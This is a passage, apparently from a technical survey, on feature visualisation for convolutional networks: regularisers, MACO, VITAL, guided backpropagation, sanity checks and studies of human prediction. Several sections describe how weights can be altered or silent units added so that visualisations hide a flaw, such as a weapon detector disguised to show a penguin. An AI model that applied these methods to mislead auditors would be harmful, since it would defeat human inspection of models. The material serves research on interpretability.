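Yosinski and colleagues combined several regularisers in 2015, including a blur applied to the image during the search. Repeated blurring has a much stronger effect than a single blur. Suppose each step adds the same amount of a broad pattern and a fine one, and each blur then keeps 99% of the broad pattern and 50% of the fine one. The broad pattern builds up to 99 times the amount added in one step, and the fine pattern to only one times that amount. But according to *Feature Visualization*, blurring also suppresses real edges. A bilateral filter, which spares strong edges, partly solves this.

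Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced for inversion, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In its simplest form, it equals 1 for both a step (0, 0, 1, 1) and a ramp (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1), but 3 for the alternating row (0, 1, 0, 1). Penalising it therefore suppresses fine stripes more than an isolated edge, even in the image for a unit that detects such stripes.

Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so a pattern survives only if the unit responds to it in slightly different positions. *Feature Visualization* credits it to work at Google in 2015, and Mahendran and Vedaldi also adopted it. For the filter *V*, averaging over shifts of −1, 0 and 1 pixels turns each row from (−1, 0, 1) into (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1)/3, so the picture shows a wider, fainter edge than the weights do.

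Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert changed the coordinates of the search instead of adding a penalty. They describe the image by its Fourier components, which are waves of different frequencies and directions, and scale each component by a factor $a_f$ that is smaller for finer waves:

$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(a\odot z)$$

The search adjusts *z*, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the scaled components into pixels. With plain gradient steps, a wave's strength in the image changes in proportion to $a_f^2$, so halving $a_f$ makes it grow four times more slowly. It was unclear whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser, because the pictures were still changing after very long runs.

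A linear unit makes the remedies comparable, because the right answer is known. If $\hat w_f$ is the filter's component at frequency *f*, the search gives these results:

| Search | Component of the picture at frequency *f* | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | $\hat w_f/(2\lambda)$ | None except contrast |
| Blur that keeps a share $B_f$ at each step | $\eta\,\hat w_f\,B_f/(1-B_f)$ | Strongly favours broad patterns |
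| L2 penalty with jitter | $\hat w_f/(2\lambda)$, averaged over the shifts | Widens edges |
| Fourier scaling, *t* steps from a blank image | $t\,\eta\,a_f^2\,\hat w_f$ | Favours broad patterns |

The L2 penalty returns the filter, but the others return a smoothed version of it. The picture alone doesn't show how much of the smoothness was already in the filter and how much the method added.

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* combines the Fourier coordinates with padding, two rounds of jitter, random scaling and random rotation, over 2,560 steps. It also separates the colours using a small table of correlations measured on the training set. It takes nothing else from images, but this table means that the full recipe, unlike the basic search, isn't strictly data-independent.

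Such methods produce readable pictures far beyond the first few layers. Zhu and Cangelosi applied one to MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, optimising images in Fourier coordinates with random transformations. Judging by eye, they reported edges and stripes in the early layers; honeycombs, grids and spirals in the middle layers; and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes in the late layers. *SALVE* (2025) still uses the older L2 and total variation penalties, along with random transformations, to draw features found by a sparse autoencoder.

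A readable picture may still show only part of what a unit responds to. For unit 143 in InceptionV1's mixed4a, one search produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then searched for several images at once and rewarded differences between them, much as Cadena and colleagues later did for VGG-19. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur was a better description of what the unit responds to. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, the reward can add unrelated details simply to make the images differ.

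### A fixed magnitude spectrum

Fourier scaling stopped working well on larger networks. Fel and colleagues compared the pictures it gave for a vision transformer with ImageNet photographs and found far more energy at high frequencies in the pictures. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), removes the search's control over that energy. Each Fourier component has a magnitude, which sets the strength of a wave, and a phase, which sets its position. MACO fixes every magnitude $r_f$ at its average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases φ:

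$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

The choice rests on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. It also halves the number of values to search over.

For a linear unit, the best phase for each wave is the filter's own, so the picture has the component $r_f\,\hat w_f/|\hat w_f|$. This keeps the phases of the filter's waves but replaces their amplitudes. A sharp edge filter and a symmetrically blurred copy of it have the same phases wherever both contain a wave, so MACO would draw them alike. Where the filter has no component, the wave still appears, with a phase left over from the starting noise. The full method follows this description less exactly because it uses random crops and added noise, but the picture still cannot show which frequencies a unit prefers, because its amplitudes come from photographs.

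MACO therefore needs images only once, to compute the average spectrum. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum. Their tests on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, also show a drawback of making the pictures look natural. In the table, FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the pictures' statistics are from those of photographs.

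| Method | Class score reached | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, without its transparency mask | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| Also without random crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| Also without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier scaling with transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier scaling without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Without these transformations, both searches produce less natural pictures that score much higher. The fixed spectrum alone has a slightly worse FID than Fourier scaling alone, but does slightly better on distance from real images of the class. Much of MACO's advantage therefore seems to depend on its crops and noise. MACO is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to draw the features behind a prediction.

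### Matching photographs instead of maximising a response

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, search for an image whose activations follow the same distribution as those of 50 reference photographs, rather than one that produces a maximal response. For each channel in a few chosen layers, VITAL sorts the activations of the candidate image and of each photograph, averages the photographs' sorted values, and penalises the squared difference between that average and the candidate's sorted values.

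Suppose that a channel has activations (0, 5, 1, 2) at four positions, and the sorted activations for the photographs average (0, 0, 1, 4). Matching by rank gives the targets (0, 4, 0, 1) and a mean squared difference of 0.75. An image that repeats the pattern that most activates the channel, with activations (5, 5, 5, 5), has a difference of 16.75. The loss therefore discourages the repetition that a channel objective rewards. But ranking the candidate image's activations determines which position gets which target, so the loss does not specify where a feature should appear. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL, like the other methods, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

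For a hidden unit, the references are the 50 training-image patches that excite it most, each from a different photograph. VITAL also multiplies every activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. Without this step, the picture for a unit that detects birds' beaks might include grass, because grass often appears in the same photographs.

For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class, and the main version leaves out relevance. In ResNet-50, the objective then includes neither the class score nor the final layer's weights, so changing those weights would not change the picture. The picture shows which features the network computes for photographs of the class, not how the class unit uses them.

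Görgün and colleagues compared class pictures for ResNet-50 by testing whether ResNet-50 itself and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, recognised them.

| Pictures | Same network | CLIP, first guess | CLIP, top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | 92.2% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 92.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 55.2% | 35.8 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 29.7% | 360.7 |
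| Fourier scaling | 21.3% | 6.7% | 18.3% | 422.4 |

CLIP recognises VITAL's pictures almost as well as photographs, so they show the class clearly. But the comparison with MACO is uneven, because VITAL used photographs of the class as a reference, while MACO used only their average spectrum. The same caveat applies to FID, which Görgün and colleagues say is aligned with their objective.

DeepInversion raises the class score while matching the means and variances that the network's batch normalisation layers stored during training. It therefore needs no images when it runs, although the stored values were computed from the training images. It works only for networks with these layers.

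MACO's scores also depend on the set-up. When Fel and colleagues drew classes from a ResNetV2, six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the pictures. Görgün and colleagues used another ResNet and a lower resolution, and that network recognised only 29% of the pictures drawn from it. A ranking from a single paper is hard to rely on when a method's score can change this much.

For 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared responses to the pictures with responses to the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. On a scale where 0.5 means neither set excites the unit more, VITAL scored 0.56, Fourier scaling 0.31 and MACO 0.26. Fourier scaling and MACO are designed to maximise a response, yet their pictures usually excited the units less than the best photographs did. This fits the loss of activation in Fel and colleagues' own tests.

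### Image generators in 2026

Zhou and colleagues replace hand-made penalties with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of images it produces, their method, EnergyDPS, aims to sample from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

by adding the gradient of the response *s* at every step. A small β gives ordinary images and a large one favours images that excite the unit. For example, if 1% of the generator's images give a response of 2 and the rest give 0, a β of 1 raises the share of exciting images to about 7%, and a β of 3 raises it to about 80%.

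The test used 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model, again found with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Four people rated the clarity of pictures that produced similar activations, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS's pictures averaged 2.92 and MACO's averaged 1.92. The main comparison did not include VITAL, so it does not show that EnergyDPS is better than VITAL. Sampling is also slower and uses more memory than a pixel search. Zhou and colleagues concede that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that the model uses but that never occurs in photographs.

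Using a generator also makes the term "data-free" ambiguous. *ProDG* (2026) makes example images for a classifier without the classifier's training or test set, which helps where privacy rules forbid access to that data, as in hospitals. But it produces them with FLUX, an image generator trained on images, so the results still depend on other people's photographs even though the user needs no data.

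### An attempt to do without photographs

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, tried to get natural behaviour inside the network without copying statistics from images. Their method optimises pixels directly, but only for class scores, so it does not draw hidden filters. It first adjusts the image until all classes are about equally likely. It then raises one class score while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly moving, scaling and rotating the image. The search takes 512 steps.

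Once the settings are fixed, the method can draw a new class without photographs, but photographs helped to choose those settings. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of transformations and kept the one whose goldfish picture produced activations most like the average for 100 goldfish photographs. The choice may matter little, since the top five combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564. The method also relies on data from ImageNet, whose mean and standard deviation are used to normalise the pixels, as is usual.

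A test on 11 classes measured how closely the ranking of activations in each layer matched the average for photographs of the class. In ResNet-18 the mean correlation was 0.54 for the generated pictures, 0.50 for individual photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. In InceptionV1 the correlations were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. Generated pictures can match the average more closely than individual photographs do because each photograph has its own background and pose, while a generated picture can contain only the features common to the class.

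They also used the pictures to make predictions. The picture for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face, so they expected ResNet-18 to do worse on gowns worn by people with darker skin. It recognised 60% of the gowns worn by darker-skinned people and 72.5% of those worn by lighter-skinned people. They report 50 images per group, which cannot produce 72.5%, and a gap of this size in samples of about 50 could easily be chance. Their prediction that a face would make the network mistake a mortarboard for a gown had stronger support, as accuracy fell from 92.3% to 70.5%. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) warns that the method may be hard to use at scale for finding triggers planted in a network, because a class has many natural features that can fill the picture instead.

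### Three ways back through a ReLU

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation pass signals back through the convolutions in the same way as ordinary backpropagation, but handle each ReLU differently. Let *a* be the ReLU's input in the forward pass, and *g* the signal it receives from the layer above in the backward pass.

| Method | Signal passed down | Result for *a* = (2, −1, 3, −4) and *g* = (1, 2, −3, −1) |
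|---|---|---|
| Gradient | *g* where *a* > 0, otherwise 0 | (1, 0, −3, 0) |
| Deconvnet | *g* where *g* > 0, otherwise 0 | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | *g* where both are positive, otherwise 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Weight-only template | *g* everywhere | (1, 2, −3, −1) |

The deconvnet therefore ignores which gates the image opened. The two small units from earlier show what each rule does. For an image with rows 0 0 1, 0 1 1 and 0 1 1, *V* gives 3 and *H* gives 1. This example leaves out overall contrast.

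| Method | Unit that adds the responses of *V* and −*V* | Unit that subtracts the response of *H* from that of *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | *V* | *V* − *H* |
| Deconvnet | Blank | *V* |
| Guided backpropagation | *V* | *V* |
| Weight-only template | Blank | *V* − *H* |
| Activation maximisation | *V* or −*V* | *V* |

The subtracting unit responds to this image with 3 − 1 = 2. The gradient's picture gives the same number, (*V* − *H*) · *x* = 2, but the guided picture gives 3. Discarding negative signals makes pictures cleaner but breaks the link between the picture and the response. The deconvnet fails on both units because it lets opposite filters cancel and drops *H*.

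Both methods' pictures also depend on the image, which may supply some of their sharp detail.

The table below compares the main families. Its legibility entries are rough because researchers tested the methods on different networks and mostly judged the pictures by eye.

| | Weight-only templates | Deconvnet | Activation maximisation | Distribution matching (VITAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs images | No | Yes, one for each picture | Not in its basic form; MACO needs an average spectrum | Yes, 50 references for each unit or class |
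| Needs a search | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs a regulariser | No | No | Yes, for readable pictures in deep layers | Yes; matching the photographs does most of this work |
| ReLU and max pooling | Opens all gates; replaces max pooling with a sum or average | Removes negative signals on the way back; uses the image's pooling positions | Keeps both as they are | Keeps both as they are |
| Legible depth | All four convolutions of LeNet, from the examples printed; a similar projection failed after three layers on ImageNet | Deep layers, partly because of detail from the image | Up to class scores, but less reliably in large networks | Class scores and some hidden units, including in large networks |
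| Cost for each picture | One backward pass | One forward and one backward pass | Hundreds or thousands of passes each way; 23–28 seconds for MACO | About 40 seconds for a class and 2–3 minutes for a hidden unit |

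## Which of these pictures can be trusted?

A picture of a unit should depend on what the network learned, match the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs, and help a person predict the unit's response. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A sharp picture may get its detail from the input image instead of the weights, and an accurate picture may be too hard to interpret.

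### Recovering the input image

Guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable image of a cat from an untrained network. Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a network with one convolutional layer of 256 random filters, a ReLU, and random weights from there to the class scores. Guided backpropagation produced an image of the cat, while the ordinary gradient produced noise.

At each position, the method adds up copies of the filters whose ReLU gates are open, which are the filters that respond positively to the patch of image *y* at that position. If the weights are random with mean zero and standard deviation *c*, the average contribution of a filter *w* is

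$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where **1** equals 1 if the gate is open and 0 otherwise. The open filters all lean towards the patch and differ randomly in other directions, so their sum resembles the patch. The ordinary gradient also multiplies each copy by a signal from the layer above. In a random network these signals are as often negative as positive, so the copies of the patch cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, and the copies add up.

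Small filters make this recovery easy. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 by 3 weights are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their tests, 64 convolutional filters gave a clearer image of a cat than 70,000 fully connected units, each with a weight for every pixel.

Training affects which parts of the photograph survive. In a trained VGG-16, patches that excite few filters disappear from the picture. This is due almost entirely to the trained convolutional layers, since the picture hardly changed when the fully connected layers above them had random weights. So guided backpropagation depends on training, but it reveals little about the class. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching to a different class score changed the deconvnet and guided pictures much less than it changed the gradient. When a tiny alteration to a photograph of a panda made the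 network label it a busby (a fur hat), the gradient changed considerably but the other two pictures hardly changed.

These experiments concern class scores. Zeiler and Fergus mainly used deconvnets to picture hidden units, and the experiments do not show how much of those pictures comes from the image.

### Randomised weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a general test of whether a picture depends on training. They applied it to saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of an image matters to a class score. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and redrew the map after each replacement. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. If a map stays the same, it cannot reveal anything about the weights that changed.

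In Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, the gradient image changed but the guided backpropagation image did not, even after all 17 blocks of layers had random weights. Smaller networks for digits and clothing gave similar results.

Another version of the test keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until their outputs matched the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images, which is possible only by memorising the labels. For an image of a 0, the guided map from such a network still marked most of the digit as relevant.

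Looking at the maps was a poor way to detect these failures. One method multiplies the gradient by the input image. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised, although their correlation with the original map, calculated with the signs of the values kept, fell to zero almost immediately. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

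*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the images. It uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed, because each map highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from a random model's map. This is compatible with image recovery, because if the trained filters determine which patches survive, the location of the surviving detail can be informative even though the detail is copied from the input.

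### The same test for templates

Adebayo and colleagues did not test weight-only templates, but their simplest example is similar. For a linear model *w* · *x*, the gradient is *w*, so random weights give a random picture. A template for a deeper unit is a product of the weights of every layer up to that unit, so randomising any of those layers changes it. Randomising a later layer does not change the template, and should not. Weight-only templates also have no input image to recover. They pass the randomisation test in its literal form.

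A viewer might still be unable to tell a trained template from a random one. Suppose that the first layer is trained and the second layer has one random weight $v_c$ for each first-layer filter $w_c$, with mean zero and variance τ². The template is $t=\sum_c v_c w_c$, and on average

$$\mathbb E\big[t\,t^\top\big]=\tau^2\sum_c w_c w_c^\top=\tau^2F$$

where *F* is the filter matrix that Beaglehole and colleagues studied. The random mixtures therefore have the same pixel correlations, on average, as the trained first-layer filters. If those filters are edges, the mixtures will look somewhat like edges too, although the second layer has learned nothing. Random weights can also produce a strong centre and coloured patches, as earlier examples showed.

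A fair test of a second-layer template would randomise only the second layer and show the resulting templates next to the trained ones. Only the differences would be evidence about what that layer had learned. For class templates, training a network on shuffled labels would be more revealing. If a LeNet trained this way still had digit-like class templates, a digit shape would not be evidence that the network had learned to tell the digits apart.

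### Networks altered to show arbitrary pictures

Activation maximisation uses the network's actual function, but its search can pass through images unlike any photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes* to make the method produce whatever pictures they chose.

They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. One of its units, *E*, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for any image that occurs during the search, from the starting noise to the finished picture. If *F* is the response of an existing unit for feathers and *D* that of a unit for doughnuts, the circuit computes

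$$A=\max\big(F-k(1-E),\,0\big)+\max\big(D-kE,\,0\big)$$

where *k* is larger than any response. On photographs, *E* = 1 and *A* equals *F*. During the search, *E* = 0 and *A* equals *D*. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a doughnut. Replacing *D* with a filter that contains the *Mona Lisa* makes the picture show the painting. With such circuits on the entire last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because *E* told photographs from search images correctly 99.5% of the time.

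Another of their methods works without such a detector. They added units to one layer of a ResNet-50, with biases so negative that no natural image activated them. Optimised pictures usually activate a network much more strongly than photographs do, so the added units became active during the optimisation and steered it. The optimisation then produced nearly identical pictures for all 512 channels in the layer, although the network's accuracy had not changed.

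An inspector could find these additions by examining the architecture. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) avoided them by retraining the existing weights so that the search ends near a chosen image while responses to ordinary images stay about the same. They made the picture for the wolf spider class in a ResNet-50 resemble a Dalmatian, which lowered accuracy by one percentage point. In another experiment, they trained a weapon detector to treat assault rifles as harmless and then disguised the feature responsible. Its picture showed a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly, so an auditor who relied on the picture would miss the flaw.

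This manipulation is easier in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, the narrowest networks lost 30 to 51 points of accuracy, compared with 2 to 5 for the widest.

Photographs offer a partial defence. Bareeva and colleagues compared the 100 test images that most excited each unit before and after altering it. From the overlap they report, about 72 of the 100 were the same for the spider unit and 91 for the rifle feature. None of the rifle feature's 100 images showed the penguin species that appears in its disguised picture. However, they cite earlier work by Nanfack and colleagues in which retraining also changed the top-ranked photographs. Agreement between optimised pictures and photographs is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't rule out manipulation by someone who controls the weights.

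### Class pictures in an unaltered network

Deliberately manipulating a network shows only what is possible, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated a picture for each class using the method from *Feature Visualization*, then measured how similar the activations it produced in each layer were to those produced by photographs of the class. They scaled the results so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class.

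The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. A picture of a cat, for example, activated these layers about as differently from cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in low-level features, but the mismatch extended to layers that respond to parts of objects. They recommend using such pictures to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it.

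Their conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images is broader than this experiment supports. They tested one recipe on one network, and only on class scores, where the correct meaning of each unit is known. They did not test pictures of hidden units, such as the curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues also tested with drawings and photographs.

Prototype Generation, Tagade and Rumbelow's method for drawing classes, provides evidence that a better method can help. In InceptionV1, its pictures matched the average activations for a class slightly better than individual photographs of the class did, so an optimised picture can evidently activate the same units as natural images. But a class average is easier to match than the individual photographs that Geirhos and colleagues used, and a single mean for the network could be high even if several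 consecutive layers matched poorly.

### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Even a perfectly natural picture of the input that activates a unit most might reveal little about the unit's response to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues consider someone who knows which inputs give the highest and lowest responses, and how large those responses are, and must predict the response to a new input. They prove that for neural networks in general, including trained ones, the prediction with the best guarantee is the midpoint of the range. Its error can be as large as half the range, and the same guarantee is possible without seeing the pictures.

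The limit applies even to linear functions with more than one input. Take two units that each see two pixels with values from 0 to 1:

$$f(x)=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad g(x)=0.1x_1+0.9x_2$$

*f* and *g* both reach their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when the two pixels are black, so their pictures are identical. When the first pixel is white and the second is black, *f* gives 0.9 and *g* gives 0.1. The pictures don't show whether the response to that input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

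A weight-only template distinguishes these units because it displays the weights 0.9 and 0.1. A search that uses an L2 penalty instead of limits on each pixel also distinguishes them, because it returns the filter. The search's limitation for linear units therefore depends on which inputs it may consider. With ReLUs, neither method works in general, because opposite filters can cancel in the template and the search can miss features that lower the response.

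The proof rules out a guarantee, but pictures of typical trained units may still be useful. The proof relies on only one other function with the same maximum and minimum but different behaviour elsewhere, and training may rarely produce that function.

### A silent unit in a template

Weight-only templates have a related weakness that follows from how they are computed. This argument does not appear in any of the papers cited here. The closest published idea is the units that Geirhos and colleagues added to ResNet-50.

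Start with a unit that outputs max(*V* · *x*, 0), where *V* is the familiar vertical-edge filter and every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Its template is *V*. Now add a hidden unit with the filter

$$P=H-V=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-2\\1&0&-1\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and a bias of −4, where *H* is the horizontal-edge filter used earlier, and connect it to the unit above with a weight of 1. The positive entries of *P* add up to 4, so *P* · *x* can never exceed 4 and the ReLU always outputs zero. The network computes exactly the same function as before. But the template ignores the bias and the ReLU, so it becomes *V* + *P* = *H*. It now shows a horizontal edge, to which the unit does not respond.

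The same construction works for any pattern. To change a template from *t* to *t′* with a connection of weight *v*, the added filter must be (*t′* − *t*)/*v*, and its bias must be at most minus the sum of the filter's positive entries.

Geirhos and colleagues call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant data. By that definition, weight-only templates fail more completely than activation maximisation. An attacker can distort a template without altering the function at all, for example by adding another unit that can never fire. The added unit contributes nothing to the response or its gradient, so it cannot affect a search that keeps pixels within their range. To distort the result of such a search, the attacker must alter the function somewhere, even if no photograph reveals the change.

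Silent units may also arise without an attacker. If a hidden unit stops firing for every training image, its gate is closed and its output is zero, so the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. Ordinary gradient descent then leaves those weights unchanged, and the old pattern remains in every template above the unit. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would gradually remove it. In Rafegas and Vanrell's LeNet, only the class templates could contain such a leftover pattern, because the network's single ReLU layer comes just before the class scores. In deeper networks, the effect depends on how many units are silent and how large their outgoing weights are.

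If pixels run from 0 to 1, a first-layer unit can never fire when its bias plus the sum of its positive weights is zero or less. This check needs only the weights and bias, and any unit that meets the condition can be dropped before computing the template. An attacker could evade the check by making the bias slightly less negative. If the unit's pattern is large and intricate, the unit would then fire only for nearly perfect copies at full contrast, which photographs might never contain. Finding such a unit would require running photographs through the network, so the check would no longer be independent of data.

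### Can people predict a unit's response?

Three related studies tested whether pictures help people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. The references were either synthetic pictures made with the *Feature Visualization* recipe or the photographs that produced the channel's most extreme responses.

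In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) instead showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and asked which copy would still excite the channel more. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the original task with nine networks and 767 units. Guessing would give 50% in all three studies.

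| Study | Participants | Synthetic pictures | Natural examples | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, two photographs | 10, then 23 in a second experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), covered squares | 323 online workers and two experts | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), two photographs | More than 1,900 online workers | Below natural examples in every network tested with both | About 80% | Not reported |

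Synthetic pictures clearly helped participants in the original experiment, but photographs helped more, and participants who saw photographs gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others. Results did not differ significantly between random units and units hand-picked for their clear pictures, which eases the worry that published examples are unusually good.

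Photographs may have had an advantage partly because the new images were also photographs, so participants could match backgrounds or whole scenes without knowing which feature mattered. Covering part of a photograph tests more directly whether participants know which feature matters, and the advantage disappeared in that task. However, participants reached 60% with no reference images, probably because the important part of a photograph is often easy to guess. Reference images of either kind added only six to eight percentage points.

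These tasks mostly used the images that drew the most extreme responses from a unit. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme photographs for two of the networks, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, accuracy with natural examples fell sharply and accuracy with synthetic pictures fell close to chance. A picture of what activates a unit most therefore gives people little help with its moderate responses. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes gave more helpful synthetic pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still better.

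*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* set a more practical task, asking 100 people to use pictures to work out which of eight possible triggers had been planted in a network. The competition report suggests that Prototype Generation, one of the entries, would need larger batches of pictures, and careful tuning to keep them varied, to find triggers reliably.

None of the three prediction studies tested weight-only templates. The 2023 study even left out the first convolutional layers, where the filter is its own template. The reason given was that people can interpret those filters by looking at them, which may be true, but the study did not measure it.

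Adding templates to such an experiment would be simple. The covered-square study showed each participant only one type of reference so that researchers could add other types later. Each unit has only one weight-only template, so the closest existing comparison is a condition in which Borowski and colleagues showed a single reference. In that condition, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph.

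A computer can also make the prediction, by picking whichever of the two photographs has the larger inner product with the template. Comparing its choices with people's would separate two kinds of failure. If the inner product were right 90% of the time and people only 55%, the template would be accurate but hard for people to interpret. If both were near 50%, the template would be a poor description of the unit.

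## Can a network be built so that its weights are readable?

A network with no nonlinear steps would have exact templates at every depth, but it could compute no more than a single linear filter. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear model correctly classifies only 23% of digits in photographs of house numbers, while a small network with one nonlinear layer reaches 83.8%. A network with readable weights therefore still needs some nonlinearity to classify images well. One option is to keep the ReLU and restrict the filters around it so that each learned number has a plain meaning. Another is to replace the ReLU with an operation that still allows exact templates.

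### Filters made of placed parts

Deep compositional networks, which Tabernik and co-workers proposed in 2016, restrict each filter to a short list of parts, each with its own position and weight. Tabernik, Kristan and Leonardis (2019), in *Spatially-Adaptive Filter Units for Compact and Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, write the slice of a filter for input channel *c* as a sum of *K* small bell-shaped bumps:

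$$k_c=\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_{cj}\,G(\mu_{cj},\sigma)$$

Here *G* is a normalised Gaussian of width σ, $\mu_{cj}$ is its displacement from the centre of the filter and $w_{cj}$ is its weight. Training adjusts the displacements along with the weights, so a bump can move by fractions of a pixel to wherever it is most useful. If $t_c$ is the template of channel *c*, the filter's own template is

$$t=\sum_c\sum_j w_{cj}\,\mathrm{shift}_{\mu_{cj}}\big(G_\sigma * t_c\big)$$

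where $G_\sigma$ is the same Gaussian centred on zero. Each part therefore appears in the picture as a slightly blurred copy of an earlier template, at its learned position. The corner detector from earlier almost has this form already. Its list would read "vertical edge, one pixel down, weight 1" and "horizontal edge, one pixel to the right, weight 1".

The restriction has little effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, an AlexNet with two to four parts per slice reached 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the standard network. ResNet-50 scored 74.1% with and without the change, and ResNet-101 dropped from 75.4% to 74.9%. An AlexNet with one part per slice in its last three convolutions, and two in the second, still reached 56.4%. For this network, then, a single blurred and shifted copy of a channel can do most of what a 3 by 3 kernel does.

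Each slice is easy to read, but a filter has hundreds of them. The AlexNet with 56.9% accuracy has 786,432 parts in 1,280 filters, or about 614 per filter, and its accuracy depends on most of them. Removing the weakest 10% after training lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but removing 35% lowered it to 47.4% and removing 66% lowered it to 1.9%. A diagram of only the strongest third of the parts would therefore describe a network that classifies very few images correctly. The ReLUs also remain, so opposite parts can still cancel in the template. In the ResNets, only the 3 by 3 convolutions consist of placed parts. The 1 by 1 convolutions, which hold 14.2 of the 21.7 million weights in the modified ResNet-50, are unchanged.

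A map of the positions alone can mislead too. In an AlexNet that Tabernik and colleagues retrained to label every pixel of a photograph, many parts in the third layer sat about 2.5 pixels from the centre. These were their starting positions in training, and their weights were negligible. Another cluster, at four pixels, had large weights but was at the furthest distance the software allowed.

The early versions were shallow and used small datasets. *Spatially-Adaptive Filter Units for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that learning every parameter of the Gaussian filters had not been feasible beyond two layers, because it took too much computation. The later networks fix the width of the Gaussians. In a three-layer network for CIFAR-10, fixing it at half a pixel reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 83.8%.

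### A fixed vocabulary of edges

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) go further in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters* and do not train the spatial kernels at all. Their network, PFNet18, is a ResNet-18 in which every convolution larger than 1 by 1 uses 16 fixed kernels of 3 by 3 weights. Eight are odd-symmetric edge filters and eight are even-symmetric, in horizontal, vertical and diagonal orientations. Each kernel's weights sum to zero. The first layer applies all 16 kernels to each of the three colour channels, giving 48 maps. Later layers apply one kernel to each channel, assigned in a fixed order. A ReLU follows, and then a learned 1 by 1 convolution mixes the maps.

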